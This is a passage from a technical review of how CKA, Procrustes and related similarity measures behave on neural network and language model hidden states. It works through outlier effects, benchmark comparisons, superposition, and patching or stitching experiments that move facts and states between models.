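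The trained models' scores support him. When each table has only one direction, CKA equals the square of Procrustes similarity, and the squares of 0.11 and 0.12 are 0.012 and 0.014. This suggests that a single direction carries nearly all the variance in each trained model and that the two directions are unrelated. The scores are also no better than chance. The 24 pairs give at most 48 rows, and effective dimension is never below 1, so shuffled CKA would average at least 1/47, or 0.021.

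The untrained models' scores probably have a different cause, the small number of prompts. With 48 prompts, two unrelated point clouds with an effective dimension of 200 would have a CKA of about 0.81 and a Procrustes similarity of about 0.94. So the untrained models need not have anything in common either. This may also explain why Usama and Chang found a higher CKA for random models than for trained ones, although they used more prompts.

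Unlike CKA, nearest-neighbor overlap was three to six times higher for the trained models. It counts only which prompts are closest, so a few large activations distort it less. The trained models seem to share some weaker structure that CKA misses because the strong directions dominate its score. This result comes from one pair of models with very different architectures, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

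### Removing or standardizing the strong directions

One way to test for this problem is to remove the strongest principal component from each model's representations and recompute the score. Another is to standardize the coordinates, dividing each by its standard deviation so that all have variance 1. In the example, both changes reverse the result if the strong direction lies along a single coordinate in each model.

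| What the models share | Original CKA | Strongest component removed | Coordinates standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong direction only | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| The 100 weak directions only | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |

Unlike removal, standardizing makes the score depend on the coordinate system, so a model and its rotated copy can get different scores. Suppose we rotate each model so that the strong direction spreads evenly over all 101 coordinates. Every coordinate then has the same variance, so standardizing divides them all by the same number and CKA stays at 0.99 or 0.01. In models trained with Adam, the largest values often lie along single coordinates, so standardizing may work well in practice, but this isn't guaranteed.

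Standardizing along the principal components instead of the coordinates would avoid this, but it gives every component the same variance, which turns CKA into a version of CCA. CCA is uninformative when there are fewer prompts than dimensions.

Removing the strong directions may also leave out part of what a model represents, if its later layers depend on them. Researchers should therefore report the scores from before and after the removal, without treating either as the true one, and state how much of each model's variance the removed directions carried.

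### Moving one prompt or one cluster

A single unusual prompt can have the same effect as a strong direction. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a table of hidden states with a copy in which some of the rows have moved a long way in one direction. Let ρ be the fraction of rows that stay in place, m the mean of those rows in the original centered table, v the average squared length of a row, and γ the effective dimension. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the table and its copy approaches

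ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/v · √γ

After centering, moving one prompt's hidden state is the same as moving all the others the opposite way, so the formula also covers a single outlier. Suppose the hidden states of 500 prompts are spread evenly over 100 dimensions, and we move one of typical length in a direction that the others do not use. As we move it farther, CKA approaches 1/499 × 1 × 10, or about 0.02, even though the other 499 hidden states are identical in the two tables.

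| Distance moved, in typical lengths | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 14 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Without limit | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Procrustes similarity has the same weakness in the limit, but it falls much more slowly. A low CKA is worth checking by plotting the lengths of the centered hidden states and recomputing the score without the longest few.

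Davari and colleagues also drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one whole cluster away from the other. The arrangement inside each cluster stayed the same, but CKA soon fell below 0.2, both for the linear kernel and for an RBF kernel with a bandwidth of one median distance. CKA with an RBF kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2 was unaffected, because that kernel depends almost entirely on close neighbors.

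A more realistic test used an image network's hidden states for 10,000 training images in ten classes, taken from the last layer before the output. Moving one class at a time in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes reduced the CKA between the original and altered states to nearly 0. The same linear classifier sorted more than 90% of the images correctly with either set of states.

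Shi and colleagues describe a more general form of this disagreement, in which two models put all the distances between prompts in the same order but one stretches the large distances more than the small ones. Every prompt then has the same nearest neighbors in both models, but their CKA is below 1. Random differences between the models' distances lower CKA only slightly, by about 0.02 when the differences are a fifth as large as the spread of the distances.

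### Rewriting a network's CKA grid

In one experiment, Davari and colleagues trained an image network further to keep its outputs close to those of the original while pushing the CKA scores between its layers toward a grid of their choice. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike to CKA, and to 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. They also produced grids in the shape of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

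They had not specified how the network should reach the target grid. When they plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers now looked alike, they found that a group of images from one class had moved far from the rest, much as in the theorem.

The experiment shows that CKA scores can differ even when accuracy is similar, but producing the difference took deliberate optimization. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter the problematic changes. They argue that the next layer can ignore the movement because its weights are perpendicular to it, but in a language model, a transformer layer first normalizes the hidden state. A large movement lengthens the hidden state, so normalization shrinks everything else in it. The next layer would have to compensate for that shrinkage, which perpendicular weights alone don't do.

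High scores can mislead as well. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was high, but the filters in those layers looked very different and were not equally useful when tested with linear classifiers.

### Tests against accuracy

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested which of three measures best tracks differences in what networks can do: CKA, Procrustes distance, or a version of CCA that gives more weight to a layer's more important directions. Most of their language experiments used BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words.

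Researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those that explained the least variance, and trained a linear classifier on what remained to tell positive from negative film reviews. The classifier was 80% accurate on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing. For each similarity measure, they recorded how many components they could delete before the altered layer was farther from the original than the same layer of a model trained from a different random seed.

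| Measure | Components deleted before the difference exceeded the seed baseline | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

A version of the layer with only about 23 of its 768 directions remaining was as similar to the original by CKA as two training runs were to each other. By that point, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

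CKA did better in the opposite test, of whether a measure is insensitive to the random seed. In a comparison of BERT models trained from different random seeds, weighted CCA placed layer 7 of one model farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA placed the two seventh layers closer together than layer 7 and either layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Procrustes placed the two seventh layers closer together than layers of the same model only when those layers were four or five apart.

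Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into a benchmark. They collected many versions of a representation, took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference, and measured each other version's distance from it. A good measure should give larger distances to versions with lower accuracy. The table shows the rank correlation between a version's distance from the reference and the difference in their accuracy.

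| What varies between versions | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
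| Both training seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes because it was never far behind the best measure. Its average lead is small, though, and CKA was slightly better at following differences between layers. Deleting the weakest components first also puts CKA at a disadvantage by design. In the fourth row, the models performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures predicted part of that difference from hidden states for ordinary sentences alone. None of them predicted much in the last two rows.

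*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, concludes that no measure was consistently best across the tests it covers. In one later test, which deleted neurons from image networks, Procrustes and CKA both tracked the changes in function better than CCA did. The ranking found with BERT could also be different for current language models, since BERT is much smaller and reads text in both directions.

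### The same function with a low score

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a low CKA. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, build on work by Theiss and colleagues that lists ways to change a layer's hidden units without changing what the network computes. Three of them are easy to describe:

- **Duplication.** Replace one unit with M copies and divide its outgoing weights equally among them.
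- **Rescaling.** Multiply a unit's activation by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. This works for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged.
- **Addition.** Add units whose contributions to the next layer cancel.

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units, each with variance 1. Replacing one unit with 100 copies of itself multiplies the variance along that unit's direction by 100. CKA between the original and altered layers is 199/(√100 × √10,099), or about 0.20, and Procrustes similarity is 0.77. If we instead add canceling units to the original layer, with a total variance of 100 along a new direction, CKA is 0.10 and Procrustes similarity is 0.71, as in the third row of the first table.

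Yamins and Nayebi prove that duplication can lower the score in representational similarity analysis, and note that linear CKA is sensitive to the same changes. They suggest reducing each network to a minimal set of distinct units and weighting those units equally. Networks that differ only by the three changes then get a perfect score. However, the minimal set is hard to find in a large network, and their proof that it is unique holds only under further assumptions about the network.

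A simpler check is to fit linear regressions that predict each model's hidden states from the other's, then test them on held-out prompts. Duplicating or rescaling features does not affect the predictions, because the regression can adjust its weights. If CKA is low but both predictions are accurate, the models probably contain the same information but differ in how much of the variance each part of it accounts for.

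These constructions apply most directly to the units inside a layer. They apply less directly to the residual stream, again because of normalization, since duplicating or adding a direction changes the length of the hidden state. The constructions show that a low CKA doesn't prove two models compute different functions, but they don't show how often two language models with a low CKA compute nearly the same one.

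### When high CKA implies high Procrustes similarity

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a good Procrustes fit after scaling. The guarantee depends on how close CKA is to 1 and on the number of dimensions, so it is consistent with the first example, where CKA was 0.99 and Procrustes similarity only 0.50.

The proof uses the Powers–Størmer inequality, which limits how far apart the square roots of two matrices can be, given the difference between the matrices. From it we can derive an explicit bound. Scale both Gram matrices to a Frobenius norm of 1, let r be the rank of their difference, and let γ_X and γ_Y be the effective dimensions. Then the Procrustes similarity s satisfies

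1 − s ≤ √(r(1 − CKA)/2) / (γ_X · γ_Y)^¼

In the example, the strong direction cancels in the difference and the weak directions remain, so r is 200. Both effective dimensions are 3.96. The right-hand side is 0.995/1.99, or 0.50, so the bound guarantees a similarity of at least 0.50. The example's similarity is exactly 0.50, the lowest the bound allows.

With the same r and effective dimensions, CKA would have to be at least 0.9996 to guarantee a Procrustes similarity of 0.90. With 500 prompts, r can be as high as 499, and an effective dimension of 50 in both models would require a CKA of 0.998. CKA scores that researchers usually call high, such as 0.9, guarantee very little about the Procrustes fit.

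### What a linear readout can recover

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA measures how well linear readouts from two models agree, averaged over many possible tasks.

A task here is a list z with one target number per prompt, such as 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. A linear readout assigns a weight to each hidden dimension, and its predictions are Xw, where w is the list of weights. Harvey and colleagues choose the w that maximizes the agreement between the predictions and z, minus a penalty on the squared size of w. The best w is proportional to Xᵀz, so the predictions are proportional to XXᵀz, or Kz. For the other model, the predictions are proportional to Lz.

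The inner product of the two models' predictions is zᵀKLz, where z is the vector of targets and K and L are the models' centered kernel matrices. If the targets for different prompts are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average of this inner product over tasks is the trace of KL, which is the numerator of CKA. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the corresponding averages for each model with itself gives CKA.

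The four-prompt tables X and Z, whose CKA is 0.47, are an example. For a task that separates only prompts 1 and 2, with z = (1, −1, 0, 0), the predictions from X and Z are (8, −8, 0, 0) and (2, −2, 0, 0), which agree perfectly up to scale. The same is true of a task that separates only prompts 3 and 4. But for a task that requires both distinctions, with z = (1, −1, 1, −1), the predictions are (8, −8, 2, −2) and (2, −2, 8, −8), and their cosine is 64/136, or 0.47. Both models contain both distinctions, but they differ in which one a readout with small weights picks up more strongly.

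Changing the penalty gives other measures. If it applies to the size of the predictions instead of the weights, a readout can amplify a weak direction with no extra penalty, and the average agreement becomes the mean squared correlation from CCA. Ridge regression penalizes both predictions and weights, and leads to a related distance called GULP.

This also explains the 0.99 in the first example. With a penalty on the weights, the predictions for an average task come almost entirely from the strong direction, which the models share. For a task that depends on a weak direction of one model, the predictions do not agree at all. The average covers arbitrary lists of targets, most of which have no practical interest, so a researcher interested in a particular task should compute zᵀKLz for that task. Harvey and colleagues give the best and worst cases over all tasks of a fixed size, which are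 the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2.

The result for Procrustes is a set of bounds rather than an equality. If the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalized tables is small, their readouts must be close on average. The converse holds only when the difference between the Gram matrices is concentrated in a few directions. In the first example, the difference spreads over 200 directions, and the bounds allow any Procrustes similarity from 0.50 to 0.87 for the same average difference between readouts. A high Procrustes similarity is therefore a stronger finding than a high CKA.

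All of this concerns information that someone could read out of the hidden states. Whether the model itself uses that information requires causal tests.

### Features that share directions

Linear readouts can also miss what two models have in common. A language model may represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a date. When features outnumber dimensions, they have to share directions, which researchers call superposition. Cárdenas Piepereit reports that Longon and colleagues argued in 2025 that superposition distorts the usual similarity measures, and that researchers need to separate the features before interpreting a score.

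Suppose two models of width two both represent four uncorrelated features, f₁ to f₄, each with variance 1. The first model stores f₁ − f₂ in one coordinate and f₃ − f₄ in the other. The second stores f₁ − f₃ and f₂ − f₄. CKA and Procrustes similarity are both 0.50, even though the models represent the same features.

The effect grows with the number of features. If two models of width d each assign the same m uncorrelated features of equal variance to random directions, their CKA is about d/(m + d), even with unlimited prompts. The baseline for two unrelated clouds has the same formula, with the number of prompts in place of m. For a width of 4,096 and 40,960 features, CKA is 0.09 and Procrustes similarity is 0.27.

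Linear regression solves the problem of duplicated units but not this one. With ten times as many features as dimensions, it would explain only about a tenth of the variance, because each model has a different set of mixtures. If only a few features are active at a time, a nonlinear method can sometimes recover them. One such method is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries of a large dictionary. Researchers can then compare the recovered features instead of the hidden states.

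Differences in packing probably lower CKA less in real models than this calculation suggests. Features differ greatly in strength, and the strongest ones dominate CKA however the weak ones are packed. Training may also lead different models to similar arrangements, for instance by putting features that rarely occur together in the same direction. A low CKA between two language models could still come from different packing of the same features, and we can't tell this apart from a real difference in what the models represent by looking at the score alone.

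## Whether similar hidden states do the same work in both models

We compute similarity scores from stored hidden states, without running either model on the other's states. A score therefore can't show whether model B could use model A's hidden states in place of its own. Three further tests come closer to showing this. Each first maps a hidden state from model A into model B's space, for example with a Procrustes rotation.

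In classifier transfer, we train a classifier on model B's hidden states and apply it to mapped states from model A. In activation patching, we run model B on a prompt, replace one or more of its hidden states with mapped states from model A, and see how the output changes. In stitching, we run the first layers of model A, map the hidden states of all tokens, and run the last layers of model B on the mapped states.

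| Test | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier transfer | A simple readout can find the same information in both models | Whether either model uses it |
| Patching | Model B's later computation responds to the mapped state much as to its own | Whether model A uses the state in the same way |
| Stitching | Model B's last layers can work from model A's states | Whether the map did part of the work |

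The four-prompt tables X and Z show how these tests can disagree. The best rotation leaves X unchanged, so model A's hidden state for prompt 3 is patched into model B as (0, 1), while model B's own state is (0, 2). A classifier that separates prompts 3 and 4 by the sign of the second coordinate works on both models' states. But if a later layer of model B activates only when that coordinate is above 1.5, it activates for model B's own state and not for the patched one. If no later layer uses the second coordinate, the classifier still works, but patching only that coordinate can't affect the output.

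### Classifier transfer

Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested whether a classifier transfers between embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, in *Ventriloquist LLMs*. They trained a linear classifier on one model's vectors, then used the same training texts to fit an affine map from another model's vectors to the first model's. They applied the unchanged classifier to mapped vectors for new texts. In 16 tests on four datasets, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points, with an average drop of about 1 point.

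They also fitted maps on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews. The next table shows the results of training the classifier on vectors from an OpenAI embedding model and applying it to mapped vectors from a Qwen model.

| Task | Guessing | OpenAI's own vectors | Map fitted on the task's texts | Map fitted on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 17% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 58.4% |
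| News topics | 25% | 92.6% | 91.9% | 79.7% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 7% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 66.7% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relationship between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task. This seems too strong, because fitting the map between the two spaces on unrelated text raised the error rate on encyclopedia categories from about 1% to 33%. That map still did far better than guessing, so part of the relationship carries over.

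The near-perfect results in the fourth column are weaker evidence than they look. An affine map followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier on model A's vectors. If news topics are easy to read in both models, a map fitted on news articles will preserve the topic information even if the two models have little else in common. A rotation fitted on general text is a stricter test because it can't amplify the directions that matter for one task.

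Usama and Chang tried to transfer a different kind of classifier. They trained it on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then used it to predict whether a second model would. It was right 66% of the time, about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%).

Even this small gain is hard to interpret. The models have different widths, and a classifier with 2,048 weights can't be applied to a hidden state with 4,096 entries without a map between them, which the paper doesn't describe. The classifier may also have learned only which benchmark a problem came from. If most models do better on science than on mathematics, recognizing the subject is enough to predict success better than chance.

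### Moving capital cities into another model

Zhou and colleagues used patching to test whether their Procrustes rotation carries facts between monolingual Goldfish models. They wrote prompts in English, French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese about the capitals of 30 countries. English was always the source, and the other five languages were the targets.

To move a fact about Japan into the German model, they took these steps:

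1. Run the English model on "The capital of Japan is" and save the hidden state at the last token of "Japan" after every layer.
2. Rotate each saved state into the German model's space with the rotation for that layer.
3. Run the German model on "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" and replace its hidden states at the last token of "Frankreich" with the rotated ones, from a chosen start layer up to the last layer.
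4. Check whether the German word for Tokyo has become more probable as the next word than it was without the patch.

Pairing each country with every other gives 870 tests per language. Zhou and colleagues reused the rotations from their sentence-matching experiment without refitting them. Those rotations were fitted to averages over whole sentences, so applying them to a single country name in the middle of a prompt is a demanding test.

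They compared the rotated states with three alternatives. Patching in the German model's own states for "Japan" shows how well the method works without transfer between models. Patching in unrotated English states tests whether the rotation is needed. Patching in random states, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the English model's states, shows the effect of a disturbance that doesn't encode a fact.

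| Source of the patched states | Success, range over five target languages |
|---|---|
| Target model's own states | 76–98% |
| Rotated English states | 66–85% |
| Random states | about 50% |
| Unrotated English states | below 50% |

German had the highest rates, 98% with its own states and 85% with rotated English ones. The rotation works even though it leaves a large residual, so the part it matches must contain much of what the target model needs for this task.

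The ranges are somewhat optimistic because Zhou and colleagues tried eight start layers for each language and kept the one that gave the best results. In a second experiment, they fixed the start at layer 2 for English and German. The success rate was 79.7% with rotated states, 97.6% with the German model's own states and 48.5% with random ones. Rotation therefore closed a little under two-thirds of the gap in success rate between random states and the German model's own.

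### Other facts

The second experiment also tested six other kinds of fact, again from English to German and with the same rotations.

| Fact | Tests | German model's own states | Rotated English states | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| Country of a city | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Continent of a country | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
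| City of a landmark | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Author of a work | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Composer of a work | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Inventor of an invention | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

Random states succeed between 5% and 64% of the time, depending on the kind of fact, so 50% is not a general chance level. For continents, the rotation succeeds 53.3% of the time, which is ten times the rate for random states, and the gap of 48 points is the largest in the table. For composers, the gap is only 14 points, and this is the only one of the seven kinds of fact for which the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

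For composers and inventors, the rotated English states did better than the German model's own states, so the German model's rate is not a strict upper limit. With 56 tests, the number that pairing eight facts with one another would give, this difference could easily be chance. All the confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the tests as independent when each fact appears in many of them.

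### What counts as a successful patch

Zhou and colleagues write that patching "flips the prediction" to the English model's answer in most cases, but their measure doesn't require the prediction to change. If Tokyo's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2% while Paris stays at 60%, the patch counts as a success, although the German model would still answer Paris. They also score only the first token of each answer.

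A patch could succeed without identifying the donor country. Suppose the rotated state represents a country in the German model, but not which one. The probability of Paris falls from 60% to 3%, and most other capitals, including Tokyo, gain a little. The patch then succeeds for almost any donor country. Comparing it with random states doesn't rule this out, because random states don't represent a country in the German model.

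The reported success rates don't establish that the rotated states identify the donor country, though this seems likely because the same rotations could pick out the right sentence among thousands. One check would be to patch in the rotated state for a third country, such as Brazil, and see whether Tokyo still becomes more likely. Another would be to test whether Tokyo gains more than the 28 capitals that belong to neither the donor nor the original country.

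Zhou and colleagues did apply a stricter measure to the affine map, checking whether the donor's capital gained more than the original one. It usually did not, because the map made the patched states so large that both capitals became more likely, so they left the map out of their main results. The size of the states is a little surprising, because a least-squares map shrinks weakly matched directions in the data used to fit it. The hidden states of single words may vary along directions in which sentence averages hardly differ, and an affine map can stretch those directions without much effect on its fitting error. A rotation would avoid this problem because it can't change the length of a hidden state.

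From the start layer onward, the German model receives a new English state at the country's position after every layer, so the result doesn't depend on its own layers turning one patched state into the next. The experiment therefore tests whether the German model's attention heads can read English states, but not whether its layers process a country name as the English model's layers do.

### A patch at a single layer

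Cárdenas Piepereit ran a harder test, in which the target model had to continue from one patched layer. He trained small neural networks to map middle-layer hidden states between the four models in his study. For 20 new questions, he checked whether each mapped state was closest to the target model's own state for the same question. The match rate was 45% to 50% in each of three pairs of left-to-right models, compared with 5% by chance. It was at chance when the target was FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions.

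He then gave the target model the prompt "Answer:" and, after one middle layer, replaced the hidden state at the last position with the mapped state for the source question. The model then generated 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the target model's representation of the generated text was closer to the source question than to any of the other 19 questions. As a control, he used the mapped state for a different question.

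| Source and target | Correct question patched in | Wrong question patched in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Unlike the capital-city experiment, this one included a wrong-question control. It shows that the effect in Phi-3-mini depends on which question the state came from, and not only on the presence of some question. But each pair had only 30 trials, with 10 questions used three times each. The 23.3% is seven successes, which could have come from as few as three questions. The result is barely significant (p = 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs), and the test treats the 30 trials as independent even though each question was repeated. Cárdenas Piepereit also discloses that AI agents ran the experiments, drafted the paper and served as its internal review panel,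 while he directed the work and reviewed their output.

Even the successful trials transferred little more than a topic. When he patched in "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini generated text about the area of a triangle. A question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about the number of legs on animals.

The two failures with Mistral-7B show that a good match between hidden states doesn't guarantee a working patch. The mapped states matched the right question as often in Mistral-7B's space as in Phi-3-mini's. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that the layer may have been a poor choice for a deeper model, or that storing the model's weights at reduced precision made it more sensitive to the patch. He tested neither explanation.

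### Reading one model's last layer with another's output matrix

In stitching, the researcher chooses the layer at which to pass one model's hidden state to the other. Gorbett and Jana chose the last layer, so they used all of model A's layers and only the output matrix of model B, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. They fitted affine maps on 4,000 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested the maps on 100 others.

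On these questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 70% and Llama-3-8B scores 58% without any mapping. The next table shows the accuracy when one model's output matrix is applied to the other's mapped hidden states.

| Layers matched by the map | Qwen states, Llama output | Llama states, Qwen output |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through | 0% | 0% |
| Second to last | 67% | 0% |
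| Last | 70% | 58% |

At the last layer, each combination is exactly as accurate as the model that supplied the hidden states. In another run in the same paper, the two scores were 68% and 48%, so differences of several points are not reliable. The overall pattern suggests that model A has computed the answer by its last layer, and model B's matrix only converts it into a token. This shows that the two models represent their answers in compatible ways, but it gives almost no evidence about how model B computes its own answers.

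Gorbett and Jana conclude from the failures at earlier layers that compatibility arises only in the last one or two layers, and that this compatibility is not evidence of shared reasoning. They seem right about shared reasoning, but the failures don't show that compatibility is limited to the last layers. They describe decoding the mapped states through the target model's output matrix. If they skipped the target's remaining layers, a score of 0% is unsurprising, because an output matrix is not built to decode middle-layer states, even from its own model. A proper test would run the mapped states through the remaining layers before decoding them.

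They also report that the maps fit the training data to machine precision at every depth. A linear map with 3,584 or 4,096 inputs couldn't fit their roughly 1.55 million matched pairs of hidden states that exactly unless the two models were already linear copies of each other, so the figure can hardly be the prediction error. It is probably the numerical error in solving the equations, so it doesn't measure how well the middle layers match.

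When the combined models wrote longer answers, the quality of the text depended strongly on the two tokenizers. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the share of tokens that matched at the same position correlated at 0.90 with text quality. All the good pairs matched on at least 67% of tokens, and all the failures on at most 24%. Human judges gave the good pairs an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for good single models.

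Some dependence on the tokenizer is expected, because the final hidden state mostly describes which token comes next, and models that split text differently have different tokens to predict. The way Gorbett and Jana matched tokens may add to this dependence. They paired each token in the target model with the source token that ends at the same character or, if there was none, with the next source token to end. In the second case, the source model has already read characters that the target model has yet to predict, so the map is fitted to mismatched states. Models with very different tokenizers have more of these mismatches.

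### High CKA on problems that models fail

Usama and Chang ask whether models with similar hidden states also behave alike. Across 91 pairs of models, average CKA was higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). It was also higher on problems where the two models in a pair gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). They conclude that similar representations don't imply similar reasoning.

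Small groups inflate CKA, and the hard group was slightly smaller than the easy group, with 201 problems compared to 224. If the true CKA and the effective dimension were the same in both, this difference in size would raise the hard group's score by less than 0.02, too little to explain the gap of 0.067. A higher effective dimension for the hard problems could explain more of it. The groups with the same and different answers vary in size from pair to pair, and the paper doesn't give their sizes, so the comparison between them is less certain.

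Both scores may still be too high in absolute terms. On all 800 problems, the average CKA between the same trained models was only 0.612. Inflation would produce lower scores on more problems, though the averages may also cover different layers. For example, a true CKA of 0.23 and an effective dimension of 800 would give about 0.61 with 800 problems and 0.83 with 224. An effective dimension of 800 is probably unrealistic for these hidden states, so inflation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Debiased CKA would show how much of the difference remains.

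The paper's other main contrast is the drop in CKA mentioned earlier, from 0.875 before a model's decision layer to 0.274 after it. The decision layer is the first layer where a classifier can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The model may not settle on its answer in that layer, because a classifier that recognizes the question's subject could already beat chance in an early layer. The 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with the average of 0.917 that the paper reports for deep layers.

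### Removing information within one model

Usama and Chang tested whether the models use the information they share. They identified the directions in each model's hidden states that best predicted a correct answer, then removed them. This changed 1.5% of answers in one experiment and 5.5% in another. They infer that models share this information but hardly use it.

The smaller number, 1.5%, comes from only five problems, the ones that all 14 models solved. That gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one changed answer. The larger number is more reliable because it comes from eight models with 60 to 100 problems each.

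These experiments remove information within one model rather than moving a hidden state from one model to another, so they can't be compared directly with the capital-city result. They also test an unusual kind of information. A direction that predicts whether the model will be right may reflect how difficult or familiar a problem is, and a model can answer without using either. If we removed the directions that represent the country in a question about capitals, we would expect many more answers to change. The low rates therefore show that the models make little use of this one signal, but not that they make little use of what they share in general.

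Usama and Chang found much larger effects with a cruder intervention, switching off single attention heads. Switching off the most influential head they found in each of six models changed between 20% and 63% of answers. But they tested only 30 problems per model, and removing a whole head disrupts much more than one kind of information.

### CKA and behavior when models interact

Similar hidden states may also predict how two models behave together. Potter and colleagues had pairs of language models play four games that reward cooperation and complete four creative tasks. In one game, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner had to guess the word from the hint and the word's first letter. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar pair. More similar pairs also cooperated more in the other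 three games, but their joint stories, poems and ideas were less original, although not every decline was statistically clear.

The relationship held after Potter and colleagues controlled for model size and differences in performance. Because early layers predicted behavior best, the researchers suggest that the relationship may depend on how similarly two models represent words and their meanings.

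This is a correlation across pairs, and no one intervened on the hidden states. Two models trained on similar text will tend to have similar hidden states and to associate the same words, so the similar hidden states may not cause the better guesses. The pairs also include each model with a copy of itself. The two share weights, training data, habits of expression and hidden states, so these pairs can't show which of those produces the cooperation. If patching that mapped one player's hidden states closer to the other's improved the guesses, that would be evidence that the hidden states play a causal role.

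### Why the interventions give such different results

The interventions range from almost complete success to almost none, but they measured different things.

| Study | Intervention | Map | Success means | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Replace one word's states from a start layer to the last | Rotation | The donor's answer becomes more likely | 66–85% |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Replace one state at a middle layer | Neural network | The text resembles the source question | 0–23% |
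| Gorbett and Jana | Read final states with another output matrix | Affine | The answer is correct | 58–70% |
| Usama and Chang | Remove directions within one model | None | The answer changes | 1.5–5.5% |

Much of the difference comes from how success is measured. A random patch makes the right capital more likely about half the time, while text unrelated to any of the 20 questions would match the correct question about 5% of the time. An experiment can therefore reach 66% on the first measure with an effect too small to register on the second. A low rate in the last row does not indicate a failed transfer, because nothing moved between models.

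The tasks also differ in how much of the output the patched state has to influence. It has to carry one fact to the next word to raise the probability of Tokyo, but it has to influence 25 tokens in a row to make a whole passage resemble a question. With each new token, the model also has more of its own text to follow.

The choice of layer probably matters just as much. If the state is replaced after every layer, the target model doesn't have to process it, and if only the final state is read, the target model does almost no computation. A patch at one middle layer must still work after all the remaining layers have processed it. Usama and Chang cite earlier stitching studies in which early and middle layers could be exchanged but late ones could not, the opposite of what Gorbett and Jana found. Both findings can be true, because in ordinary stitching the target's remaining layers run and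 can correct small errors in the mapped states, which an output matrix can't do.

The effect of the type of map is harder to judge because the studies used different models as well as different maps. The Goldfish models share one architecture and width, so a rotation should be more likely to work between them than between Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B. A test could separate the effect of the map from that of the models by using each type of map to patch the same facts at a single layer between the English and German Goldfish models, then counting how often the donor's capital becomes the top prediction.
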